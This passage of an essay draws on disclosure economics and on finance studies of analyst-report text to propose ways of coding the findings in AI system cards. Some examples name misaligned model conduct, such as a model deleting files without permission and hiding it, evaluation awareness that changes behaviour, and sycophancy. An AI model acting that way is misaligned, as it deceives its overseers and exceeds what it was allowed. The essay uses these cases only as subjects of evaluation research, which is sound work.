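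Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, explain how this "unraveling" works. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand apart from the others. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. If this worked for AI, a developer that reported "fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded" would have a rate just under 5%, and one that left out a standard test would have done as badly on it as possible.

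Unraveling depends on strong assumptions, including that buyers can easily check the statements. Grossman's example of a claim buyers can't check is a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say what "best" means. Calling a model "well aligned" has the same problem. Many precise statements in system cards are also hard to check, because the tests are private and only the developer has the transcripts. When buyers can't check quality, Grossman's remedy is a warranty tied to something observable, such as a lawyer charging far less after losing a case.

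Readers must also know that the writer has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that full disclosure breaks down when they don't, because a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. Suppose 10% of models have a certain flaw, and developers publish good results and stay silent about bad ones. If every developer runs the test, silence means that the model has the flaw. If only half of them do, the silent group consists of the 50% of models that weren't tested and the 5% that failed. About 18% of that group have the flaw, so silence is still mildly bad news but no longer proves that a model is flawed. OpenAI said nothing about sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, but it had no result to withhold, since none of its release tests measured sycophancy. If a developer listed every test it ran, readers could learn much more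 from its silence about a result.

Hummel and colleagues also predict that a manager who only wants a high share price will withhold the worst news and disclose the moderately bad, while one whose interests roughly match the investors' will disclose the worst and withhold the moderately bad. They present this as untested, but it's a reason not to assume that a developer frank enough to describe a shocking episode has also described the moderately bad ones.

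Readers also have to be suspicious enough of omissions. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the recipients were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get little such feedback, since they seldom learn what a report omitted.

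Requiring disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that sellers who must publish everything they find may investigate less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects.

A writer who reports every result honestly can still choose which test to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who must report an investigation's full outcome but decides how to investigate. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50%. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can choose one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. That is 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and convicting is still correct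 by the 50% standard. A developer that picks its own tests has similar freedom, so a description of how it chose them can be as useful as the results.

### The cost of being caught

In practice people can lie, but lying may have consequences for them. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender who wants to seem better than they are, and for whom a bigger lie means a larger penalty, more effort to falsify evidence, or more discomfort. In the model, almost everyone exaggerates. Readers expect this and discount every claim, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than they really are.

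Such prose still contains information. Low-quality senders make claims that readers can tell apart, while higher-quality senders cluster at the top of the scale, where they can't exaggerate any further. The more lying hurts senders, the closer their claims come to the truth. For a developer's risk labels, this suggests that the most reassuring label reveals the least, and that a move away from it, like Anthropic's from "very low" to "low", deserves more attention than the mild wording implies.

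The argument fails if nobody could ever catch the lie, or if readers can't judge how strongly the writer is tempted to lie and so don't know how much to discount the claim. Hummel and colleagues treat company forecasts as truthful partly because US securities law penalises forecasts made in bad faith. Readers can also check an earnings forecast against actual earnings within months, but there may never be a result that clearly contradicts a claim that misalignment risk is low.

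### Cheap talk

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that are free to make and impossible to check. The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), finds that cheap talk can convey information if the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough, but only in coarse categories.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a version simple enough to calculate. Let a model's safety be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and wants the reader's estimate to exceed it by b, while the reader wants an accurate estimate. Exact numbers can't be credible, because a developer whose readers believed them would always add b. Categories can be credible if each is wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1, there can be two categories: "worrying" for models below 0.3 and "fine" for the rest. The reader's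 estimates are then the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the developer truthfully reports "worrying".

When b is 0.02, the developer can credibly use as many as five categories, but when b is 0.25 or more, it can't credibly use even two. The categories widen towards the top, so bad news is more precise than good news, as it also is when the developer loses something by lying. The argument fails when a developer wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth is, because it would then always choose the most flattering category. It also fails if readers have stopped paying attention, because the developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully.

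Comparisons may be believable even then. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller wants to sell one of two products and doesn't care which. The buyer can therefore believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer might be believable when it says that its model is weaker on privacy than on weapons, even if its claims about overall safety are worthless. But Wolitzky doubts that the seller would stay honest if its preferences changed slightly. A developer whose customers cared much more about privacy than about weapons would have a reason to reverse the comparison.

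## How finance researchers tested the text of analyst reports

Stock analysts at banks and brokerage firms write reports on listed companies for investors. Almost every report contains an earnings forecast and a recommendation such as "buy" or "hold", and most also contain a price target, the share price the analyst expects within a year. Most of the rest is prose explaining these items. Researchers can therefore test whether the prose contains information that the forecast, recommendation and price target leave out.

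Researchers usually use the share price to measure how investors react to a report. If a share rises 3% in the days around the report while the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 2%. The total over several days is called the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. Investors react to every report within days, and an earnings forecast means much the same thing whichever bank issues it.

Recommendations are about as coarse as AI developers' risk labels. Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2003), in *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, found a "sell" or "strong sell" in only 0.5% of the 1,126 reports they collected, so analysts expressed nearly every opinion, even serious doubt, as "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". About two-thirds of the reports repeated the previous recommendation. Investors could learn something from a missing price target, because analysts tended to leave targets out when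 the news was bad. More than 90% of "buy" and "strong buy" reports had a target, compared with 11% of reports that repeated a "hold". Of the downgrades without a target, 63% followed a report that had included one.

### Counting arguments by hand

Asquith and colleagues collected reports dated 1997 to 1999 by 56 analysts, all of whom had ranked first in their industry in an investor survey. The researchers and their assistants read every report. They listed 14 topics, including revenue growth, management, competition and risk, and gave a report +1 for a positive remark on a topic and −1 for a negative one. They called the sum the report's "strength of arguments". They chose not to score intensity, because one analyst's "large" may be another's "very large". A passing remark about debt therefore counts as much as three pages on collapsing sales.

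They then estimated this regression:

CAR = α₀ + α₁·EarningsRevision + α₂·Upgrade + α₃·Downgrade + α₄·TargetRevision + α₅·Arguments + α₆·Affiliation + ε

The two revision terms are percentage changes since the analyst's previous report, because investors already know the old forecasts. Upgrade and Downgrade are each 1 or 0. Affiliation runs from 0 to 2, with one point if the analyst's bank has underwritten the company's securities and another if it holds the company's shares. The error term, ε, is the part of the return that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest is α₅, the difference in return between two reports with the same numbers when one makes one more positive argument on balance.

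The estimate of α₅ was 0.0104, or about one percentage point of return per argument. Adding arguments and affiliation to the numbers raised the adjusted R², which includes a penalty for extra variables, from 21.9% to 25.3%. Affiliation had almost no effect, so the gain came from the arguments. Only 390 reports had all the necessary data.

The arguments also explained some of the effect first attributed to the labels. Before the arguments were added to the regression, an upgrade with no change in the forecasts was associated with a return of 2.7%. Afterwards, an upgrade with no arguments in its favour on balance was associated with a return of 0.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of investors' apparent reaction to the word "upgrade" was probably a reaction to the reasons for it.

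Each negative argument lowered the return by about 2 points, while each positive one raised it by only 0.7. The results for individual topics were much noisier. When the researchers entered all 28 kinds of remark separately, nine were significant at the 10% level in the expected direction, compared with about three expected by chance. Criticism of management was associated with higher returns, which is hard to explain except as noise.

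The link between arguments and returns also depended on the type of report. Among reports with no other company news nearby, each argument was associated with a 2.6-point difference in returns for downgrades and a 0.8-point difference for reports that kept the old recommendation. In upgrades, stronger arguments were instead associated with slightly lower returns, though the evidence for this was weak. Investors may act on an upgrade without reading further, but read the text more closely when the recommendation is lowered or unchanged.

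### Classifying sentences by machine

Huang, Zang and Zheng (2014), in *Evidence on the Information Content of Text in Analyst Reports*, used a computer to classify the sentences of 363,952 reports as positive, negative or neutral. Their method, naive Bayes, learns from hand-labelled sentences how often each word occurs in each class. It then combines the probabilities of the words in a new sentence to choose the most likely class. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent. It may therefore classify "losses narrowed" as negative if "losses" is common in negative sentences.

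A report's tone is the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. In outline, the regression is:

CAR = β₀ + β₁·Tone + β₂·RecommendationRevision + β₃·EarningsRevision + β₄·TargetRevision + γ·Controls + ε

The revision terms keep the effects of an analyst's revisions from being attributed to tone. Upbeat prose tends to accompany upgrades, so without the β₂ term it would seem to move prices even if only the upgrades did. The β₃ and β₄ terms account for higher earnings forecasts and higher price targets in the same way. The controls cover what investors already knew, such as the share's recent return, and features of the company, such as its size. A positive β₁ then means that among reports with the same revisions on similar companies, those with more favourable prose had higher returns.

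Huang and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.021. A one-standard-deviation increase in tone was associated with a two-day return that was 0.41 percentage points higher. In a 50-sentence report, an increase of that size is roughly ten neutral sentences becoming positive. Investors again reacted more strongly to negative text than to positive. The text also predicted the company's earnings growth over the following five years, which a share-price reaction alone could not have shown.

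The result held up when *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts* (Lv, 2024) repeated the analysis on a later sample, with a coefficient of 0.022. Lv then measured tone with BERT, a language model that takes the surrounding words into account. A one-standard-deviation increase in this tone was associated with a three-day return 0.95 percentage points higher, compared with 0.54 for the naive Bayes version. With both in the regression, the naive Bayes score was no longer significant. If a study finds no effect using a crude measure of tone, the text may still contain information that the measure missed.

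### Replacing tone with the full text

Tone is a single number, so it leaves out most of what a report contains, much as a headline safety score does. Lv instead used a language model to turn each report into an embedding, a list of 5,120 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Reports with similar content get similar lists.

An ordinary regression with 5,120 inputs would fit a lot of noise in the data, so Lv used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and tested it on later years than those used for training. The sample was 122,252 reports on companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, and the test period was 2015 to 2023. The out-of-sample R² is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared returns. It is zero for a model that does only as well as always predicting no reaction, and negative for a worse one.

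| Information given to the model | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Revisions of recommendation, earnings forecast and price target | 9.01% |
| Revisions plus 14 other numerical measures | 9.08% |
| Best tone score alone | 3.68% |
| Full text alone | 10.19% |
| Full text with all numbers removed | 10.95% |
| Revisions plus tone | 9.49% |
| Revisions plus full text | 12.28% |

The text alone did slightly better than the revisions alone, but the difference was only marginally significant. More importantly, adding the text to the revisions produced a gain of 3.27 points, about a third of what the text explains by itself. The other two-thirds overlaps with the revisions, so measuring only the text would have overstated its incremental information about threefold.

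Tone accounts for little of the gain. Adding tone to the revisions raises R² by 0.48 points, about a seventh of the gain from adding the full text. Once the full text is in the model, tone adds nothing significant. Most of the added information comes from what analysts wrote about and in what context, rather than how favourable they sounded.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain because it differs between two versions of the paper. Lv's July 2024 draft, based on the same number of reports, gives the same 10.19% for text alone but 15.6% for text and numbers together. Numbers therefore add 5.4 points to the text in the draft and 2.1 in the later version.

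### Which passages carry the value

To find out which topics mattered, Lv had language models sort about 7 million sentences into 17 categories and divided the R² among them using Shapley values. A Shapley value is a topic's average contribution over every order in which the topics could be added. Suppose topic A alone explains 4% of the variation in returns, topic B alone explains 3%, and together they explain 6%. A adds 4 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. B's share is 2.5, and the two shares add up to 6.

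Analysis of the income statement (sales, costs and profit) accounted for 67% of the text's explanatory power but only 17% of its sentences. Within this topic, interpretation contributed nearly three times as much as reported figures, and discussion of past results contributed three times as much as discussion of expected results. Most other topics, including the 8% of sentences on risk factors, contributed little or nothing. A long section on risk can apparently give investors little new information, at least over three days.

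The ranking of topics depends on the outcome measured. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, used the text of 1.2 million reports to predict returns over the next 12 months. Passages about strategy and long-term prospects were the most valuable. They made up 15% of the content but accounted for 41% of the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a portfolio built on the predictions. Financial analysis, the largest category, accounted for only about 16%, probably because investors price it in at once, which leaves little of it to predict later returns.

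Lv's combination of text and numbers explained 20.9% of the reaction when an analyst changed the price target and 3.6% when the target stayed the same. When the earnings forecast stayed the same, the combination explained no significant share. An analyst can repeat a "buy" while cutting the price target, so many reports that repeated a recommendation did contain a change. This could reconcile Lv's results with the earlier finding that arguments matter in those reports. When a report's verdict stays the same, its text seems most worth reading if something else in the report has changed.

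### Text that predicts the analyst's own mistakes

If a report's text predicts how far its forecast will miss, the text contains information that the forecast does not. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, tested this with 1.1 million reports from 115 brokerage firms. Ke removed all numbers from the text and converted it to embeddings. For each analyst with more than 300 forecasts, Ke then trained a model to predict the forecast error (actual earnings minus the forecast) from the embeddings.

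The average R² on reports held back from training was about 0.08 for forecasts one year ahead, and it was positive for 210 of 247 analysts. It was 0.20 at two years and 0.30 at five, though only seven analysts had enough five-year forecasts to be included. When Ke corrected the forecasts by the predicted error, the mean squared error fell by 9.5% at one year and 24% at two. In Ke's example, an analyst is usually too optimistic about product launches, so the model learns that the forecast is probably too high when this analyst writes about a launch.

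Ke assigned reports to the training and test sets at random rather than by date, which weakens the test. Two reports by the same analyst on the same company, a month apart, often forecast the same year's earnings and miss in the same direction. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can do well by using clues to the company and period, without learning anything about the analyst's habits. That advantage would be missing when the model is used on next year's reports.

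Ke's predictions of earnings themselves are a stricter test, because the models used the previous ten years of data to make predictions for the following year. Text alone had an R² of 0.20 at one year, far below the 0.77 of analysts' consensus forecast, but at five years text reached 0.40 and the consensus only 0.02. Ke then put the text in a regression with the consensus and a forecast based on 153 company characteristics. The text remained significant at every horizon, but in a sample of tens of thousands even a very small contribution can be highly significant. The part of the text forecast that the other two could not account for explained almost none of the variation in earnings one year ahead, and only 2.3% five years ahead.

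Ke attributes the errors mainly to analysts misjudging certain kinds of information, but analysts might also shade their numbers on purpose, for example to win business for their bank. If so, their prose would reveal what they really thought. Ke found that the errors were about equally predictable for experienced and inexperienced analysts and for large and small firms, and took this as evidence against deliberate shading, without ruling it out. The evidence is weak, because at three years the errors were noticeably more predictable at firms covering fewer stocks, and a firm's size is a poor measure of whether it wants a particular company's business.

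### Persuasion or information

A share price measures only readers' reactions, so it can't separate persuasion from information. Later earnings are a better test, since how well an analyst writes is unlikely to change how much a company sells. Huang and colleagues' five-year growth result and Ke's earnings predictions are therefore evidence that the text contains information, though they don't show that all of the price reaction was justified.

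Lv's study of 12-month returns gives some reason to think that investors did not absorb the text of analyst reports correctly at once. A portfolio that bought the shares with the best text-based predictions and bet against those with the worst earned 1.04% a month, or 0.68% after adjustment for standard risk factors. If investors had absorbed the text correctly, there should have been little left to earn. Most of the predictability came from reports that followed bad news and had a negative tone, often with a downgrade, but described good long-term prospects. The shares they covered tended to recover.

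Lv concludes that the market overreacts to bad news about the near future and that analysts may contribute to this while also giving reasons to expect a recovery. Some of investors' stronger reaction to negative text may therefore be excessive. Tone scores can also mislead, since a tone score would have marked these reports as bad news although their text pointed to good returns.

Price changes could also influence what analysts write. Lv's main measure of returns begins the day before the report, so an analyst may be describing a price fall that has already happened. Asquith and colleagues also found that 41% of reports had a different date from the one in a database of announcements, usually a later one. Lv tried other windows, including one that begins on the day of the report, and the text still explained about 7% of returns, down from 10%. This only partly answers the objection, because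 the price can move in the morning before an analyst finishes the report that afternoon.

### Missing numbers and other news

Text that repeats a number, such as a company's profit margin, can look like new information if the regression leaves that number out. To check for this, Lv deleted every number from the reports, and R² rose slightly, from 10.19% to 10.95%. Adding 14 more numerical measures to the revisions barely improved on the revisions alone. Together these checks make it unlikely that the result depends on figures copied into the text. But deleting the digits doesn't remove all the quantitative information. "Earnings were far below our estimate" still tells a reader the direction of the miss and something about its size. The studies show only that text adds information to the particular numbers in the regression, and other numbers might express the same information.

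Analysts might also be repeating what the company has just announced. About 53% of the reports that Asquith and colleagues collected came out within four days of other company news, but dropping those reports hardly changed the results. Lv ran a stricter test, comparing reports published the day after an earnings announcement with transcripts of the calls in which managers discussed those earnings with investors. The transcripts alone explained 4.2% of returns, the analyst reports alone 9.7%, and the two together 12.0%, so the analysts added a good deal to what managers had said.

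### Language models that know the future

A language model trained on text from 2023 may have been trained on accounts of a company's collapse in 2020. When it processes a 2019 report on that company, this later information could affect the embedding, and an apparent forecast would then partly reflect the actual outcome. Testing on later years doesn't solve the problem if the language model's training text also covered those years.

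A clean test uses only reports written after the model's training data ends. Lv did this for 2023 and got an R² of 9.3%, close to the main result. In the second paper, Lv repeated the test with four models whose training data ended between December 2018 and March 2023. The portfolios still made money, with monthly returns between 1.76% and 5.28%. These returns are higher than the 1.04% for the whole period, but the increase may not mean much because some of the test periods are short.

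Ke's reply is less convincing. Ke argues that analyst reports were probably not in the training data because they are not freely available online. But ordinary news in the training data would be enough to reveal what happened to a company after a report. Ke used a model released in 2024 on reports that end in September 2023, so no part of the sample allows a test free of this problem.

The older studies used either people reading reports from the 1990s or a classifier that counts words, so a language model's memory can't have affected their results. Both approaches showed that the text adds information to the numbers. That finding is therefore fairly secure, though the size of the gain from full-text methods is less certain.

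### What carries over to AI evaluation reports

A researcher studying system cards could follow the same procedure, with safety scores in place of the analysts' numbers. As in finance, the researcher should probably use changes in the scores from the previous model, because readers already know the old results. The finance results are also a reason to measure more than tone, and to choose the outcome before deciding which passages matter.

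AI safety has no equivalent of the share price. Investors with money at stake read an analyst report within days, and the price combines their judgements. A developer's own share price, if it has one, depends on much besides the safety of one model. Researchers would have to use incidents or outside test results instead, which are rarer and often arrive months later. But unlike a price, an incident doesn't depend on readers' opinions, so persuasive writing can't produce one by impressing them.

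An analyst who warns about falling sales can do little to stop them, but an AI developer that reports a dangerous behaviour in its model can fix it before release. If it does, no incident will follow, and an accurate warning will look like a false alarm.

The shortage of reports is at least as serious. Free Systems' comparison site lists 28 system cards, while Lv had 122,252 analyst reports. If a single measure of the text, chosen in advance, added as much to the scores as the full text did in Lv's study, a standard rough calculation shows that a researcher would need about 210 independent reports for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level. If the measure added only as much as tone did, the researcher would need nearly 1,500. With 28 reports, the measure would have to explain more than a fifth of the variation that the scores leave unexplained to have the same chance of detection.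 A model with 5,120 inputs is not feasible with so few reports. Hand-coding a few well-chosen features, as Asquith and colleagues did, is more realistic.

Holding the scores fixed is also harder for AI reports than for analyst reports. Several analysts forecast the same company's earnings, so a researcher can compare different texts about one outcome. AI developers build their own tests, and a model usually has only one system card. If two cards report the same refusal rate on different tests, the scores aren't comparable, and text that only describes how hard a test was could seem to predict incidents.

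Analysts write about other firms, but AI developers usually write about themselves, so a system card is more like a company's own earnings release. Companies are known to manage the tone of those releases. Outside evaluators such as METR are more like analysts, and they too depend on the company for access. Asquith and colleagues suggest that analysts soften negative reports partly because managers are a key source of information and may retaliate.

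Analysts also have conflicts of interest. In the same sample, the analyst's bank had an underwriting relationship with 53% of the companies and held shares in 84%. Across all reports, these ties made no measurable difference to how investors reacted. But investors reacted more negatively to downgrades when the bank had ties to the company, perhaps because they assumed that an analyst with reasons to be kind would not criticise without cause. By the same reasoning, an admission in a developer's own report should count for more than the same statement from an outsider. The evidence is thin, since the downgrade result was only just statistically significant and came from at most 65 downgrades.

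## Turning the text of evaluation reports into data

To test whether the text of evaluation reports adds information to the scores, a researcher has to turn the text into a table. Each row is one finding, and each column records something about it, such as how severe the behaviour was. There are few enough reports for people to read them all, but the rules for filling in the table must be clear enough that two people reading the same report would make nearly the same entries.

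### Collecting every version

Free Systems' collection is a convenient starting list, with 28 models and the month of each release, from April 2025 to September 2026. More than half of the entries come from two developers, OpenAI with nine and Anthropic with seven. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have separate entries although Anthropic covered both in one system card, so the collection represents at most 27 reports. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5.5 are missing. A researcher should therefore set a rule for inclusion before reading any reports, such as including every system card that certain developers published between two dates.

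Developers also edit system cards after publishing them. Three versions of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 are online at separate addresses. The first has no change log, so someone who downloaded only that version would not know about the later edits. The log in the latest version lists changes on three dates. Some are trivial, such as making capital letters in footnotes consistent. But on 10 February, Anthropic corrected a benchmark score by a tenth of a point and narrowed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card.

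Other edits change or remove facts. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic first reported that the only puzzles in the model's training data from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training puzzles. It later corrected this because the data had also included the public test puzzles. The published scores came from a different set. After changing some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic rewrote their description and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards because it considered the footnote no longer relevant. The footnote may well have been out of date, but it was information available to readers at launch.

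The data need to include the date each version of a report became public. Suppose a developer publishes a report on the 5th of a month, an incident happens on the 8th, and the developer adds a warning to the report on the 10th. A researcher who codes only the latest version will mistake the warning for a prediction of the incident.

Later explanations raise the same problem. In the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk, which suggests that the "low" in its June card was loose wording. The researcher should still code the June card as "low", because readers in June didn't have the July explanation.

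Tracking sites can help date changes to reports. ConductAtlas (2026) saves dated copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, each with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the contents that changes if they do. The hash changed between 2 and 11 August 2026, but only because OpenAI had replaced a link under "Keep reading". Someone still has to compare the versions to see whether a change matters.

The researcher must then extract plain text from the files, which causes more errors than one might expect. Loughran and McDonald (2016), in *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance*, describe a 2004 filing in which an electricity company had formatted every paragraph as a table. A program that removes tables before analysing the prose would delete every paragraph. In the Opus 5.5 card, a page break falls in the middle of a sentence, so careless extraction produces "In 2 multi-turn testing", where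 the 2 is a page number. Loughran and McDonald recommend publishing an appendix that explains exactly how the researchers processed the text. A third party provides a plain-text copy of Anthropic's Fable 5 card, which saves work if the researcher checks it against the original.

### Splitting a report into findings

A finding is one statement about one behaviour, test or conclusion. A sentence reporting that a model deleted files without permission and then hid the deletion contains two findings, because a model could do either without the other. A caveat about a test also counts as a finding.

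Section headings are little help in locating findings. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A person or a program therefore has to read the whole report to find a particular result.

The best evidence that people can turn a report's text into data by hand is *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues at McMaster University and Université Côte d'Azur. They extracted 74 claims from OpenAI's roughly 60-page system card and traced them to 22 implicit requirements, things the model apparently had to do or avoid, such as producing fewer hallucinations than earlier models. Two annotators, one specialising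 in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected the claims, then settled the list with a third expert in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks.

Twenty-nine claims supported the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, while fairness had only one, a single benchmark result. OpenAI had discussed the chemical and biological evidence together, but when Khuu and colleagues separated them, they found much less chemical evidence. A count of claims measures how much a developer wrote about a subject, not how dangerous the model is. But the exercise shows that careful readers can find gaps that the report's organisation hides.

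A study of incremental information would need a broader definition of a claim than this one, which covers statements about what a model can or can't do and about threats that the developer has reduced. It might not cover caveats about a test, such as Apollo Research's caveats about its own Astra result.

The work is slow but manageable. Ten hours of meetings between three experts take 30 hours of expert time, not counting the reading. A 200-page Anthropic card with the same density of claims would contain about 250 claims and need 100 hours of expert time in meetings. Coding only a random sample of pages would take less time, but it would miss most rare episodes. If a 200-page card describes a serious incident on one page, a sample of 30 pages has a 15% chance of including it.

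### Coding each finding

The coder first links each finding to the headline score it repeats, explains or qualifies. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the opening safety summary reports the best results so far on the company's automated behavioural audit and more resistance to prompt injection than Opus 5. The coder links a finding about prompt injection to the second claim, but records that no headline score covers a finding about help with illegal drugs.

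Readers differ in which scores they have seen, so it is worth coding twice whether the scores include a finding, once against the launch post and risk labels and once against every number in the report. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates alignment risk as "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The label leaves out the comparison with previous models, so the coder should enter the risk level and the comparison as separate findings.

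Severity needs a scale with a written description for each step. A simple scale is 0 for no harm, 1 for inconvenience, 2 for limited and reversible harm, 3 for serious or lasting harm, and 4 for many deaths. The coder also notes whether the severity refers to something the model did or only to the subject of a test, as when a model fails a question about poisons.

For frequency, the coder copies the count, the total and the unit where the report gives them. If the report says only "rarely", the coder enters "rarely", because the writer could have meant one run in 50 or one in 50,000. Even an exact figure is easy to record wrongly. The 43% for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which awareness affected something the model did. On the scale that cheema quotes, scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and clear awareness that had no effect. Entering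 "aware of the test in 43% of transcripts" would therefore be wrong, and the true share can't be worked out from that figure.

The coder should record the developer's stated confidence in a separate column. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic said it had moved its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty. If the coder records only the new label, the change will look like evidence that this model behaved worse. Most findings come with no stated confidence, and the coder should record that as missing rather than as high confidence.

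Place means the page and section, and whether the passage is in the summary or the body. Researchers need this to measure the summary gap, the difference between how the two present the same results. The coder should also record who wrote the passage. According to METR (2026), METR drafted the summary of outside testing in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR then approved it. This summary should have a different code from text that Anthropic wrote alone or that METR published without the company's review. METR also says it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The coder should enter this as a caveat beside Anthropic's statement that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion on AI research.

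Every row should quote the text that justifies its codes. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the relevant passage from the Claude 4 system card for its transparency scores, so that anyone who disagrees with a score can see the evidence for it.

Most existing schemes code how much developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven companies' tests for dangerous capabilities by level of detail and by whether the results include human and AI baselines, and it gives page references. Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 card compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how verifiable and transparent the cards are. These schemes show that people can compare reports from different companies systematically. But a developer that describes an alarming incident in detail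 scores well on disclosure, so a disclosure score can't replace a severity code.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest automatic method is to count favourable and unfavourable words from a list. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it misclassifies technical language. Loughran and McDonald give examples from finance. If "best" counts as positive, reports from the retailer Best Buy look very positive. If "may" counts as a sign of uncertainty and the program ignores capital letters, measured uncertainty rises every May. Some widely used lists count "mine" and "death" as negative, which makes reports from mining and health companies look extremely pessimistic.

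The mining example matters most for AI. Random errors would only add noise, but these errors vary with the industry, so a supposed measure of tone partly measures what a company does. In a system card, words like "attack", "weapon" and "deception" mostly name the subjects of tests, so a developer that tests for more dangers will use them more often and look worse. A word count can also err in the other direction by treating "responsible" as praise every time a report mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

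A trained classifier learns from sentences people have labelled, as naive Bayes did with analyst reports. It can learn that "attack" is neutral in a description of a test, but it needs many examples, and serious findings are rare. If one sentence in 100 describes serious misconduct, labelling 2,000 sentences yields only about 20 examples. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, so researchers have to report what share of the serious findings their classifier caught. If most of the examples come from one developer, the classifier may learn that developer's style, so a fair test uses reports from companies that are not in the training set.

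Language models can label text with few or no labelled examples, take a whole passage into account, and cost very little to use. Mamirov and colleagues used three models to judge whether documentation for 50 AI models covered each of 23 topics in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out, and took the majority answer. This cost under $3 in total, or about a quarter of a cent per topic for each AI model. They tested the system on documentation for many kinds of model, which shows that it can handle varied documents. A researcher would have to compare its labels with labels from people to learn whether they are right.

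A majority vote helps only if the models make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all misread the same passages, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Khuu and colleagues avoided language models because they invent things. If every code must include an exact quotation, a program can catch invented quotations by checking that the words are in the report, but it can't catch a misreading of real words.

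A sensible compromise is to have a language model search for candidate findings, and have people code them and read a random sample of the sentences the model rejected. If a sample of 300 contains no serious finding, as many as 1% of all rejected sentences could still contain one.

### Checking the codes

Human coders should work separately before discussing anything, so that the researcher can measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 findings as severe, but only five of these are the same. They agree on those five and on 85 that neither marked, which is 90%. By chance alone they would agree on 82%, because both would say "not severe" 81% of the time and both "severe" 1% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

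κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is mediocre even though the coders agree on 90% of findings, because each rated as severe only half of the findings that the other did. Khuu and colleagues settled their list by discussion and published no such coefficient, so readers can't tell how far the annotators' first lists differed. They did publish the passage behind each claim, and they noted whether each definition of an ambiguous term, such as "deception", came from OpenAI or from themselves. Another team could therefore repeat the coding and measure the agreement.

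A coder who sees "0.063% of tasks" beside a description may rate the conduct as less severe because the number is small. The severity code would then partly repeat the score. To check for this, the researcher masks all digits, phrases like "roughly half as many" and labels like "low", then codes the passage again. If the severity codes change noticeably, the researcher should use the ones from the masked text. Frequency has to be coded from the original text, since masking removes it.

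Wording can affect the code a tool assigns to a passage even when the facts stay the same. "The model deleted the customer database without asking" and "the model went ahead with removing the customer database before checking with the user" describe the same act, but the second sounds milder. To test for this effect, the researcher rewords a sample of passages, has a person confirm that no fact has changed, and runs the tool again. Language models can also give different answers to an identical passage, so the researcher compares the changes after rewording with the changes after rerunning the original text. A second test is needed because a tool that rated every passage 2 for severity would pass the first. In this test, the researcher changes a fact and keeps the rest of the sentence the same. If "customer database" becomes "temporary file", the severity rating should fall.

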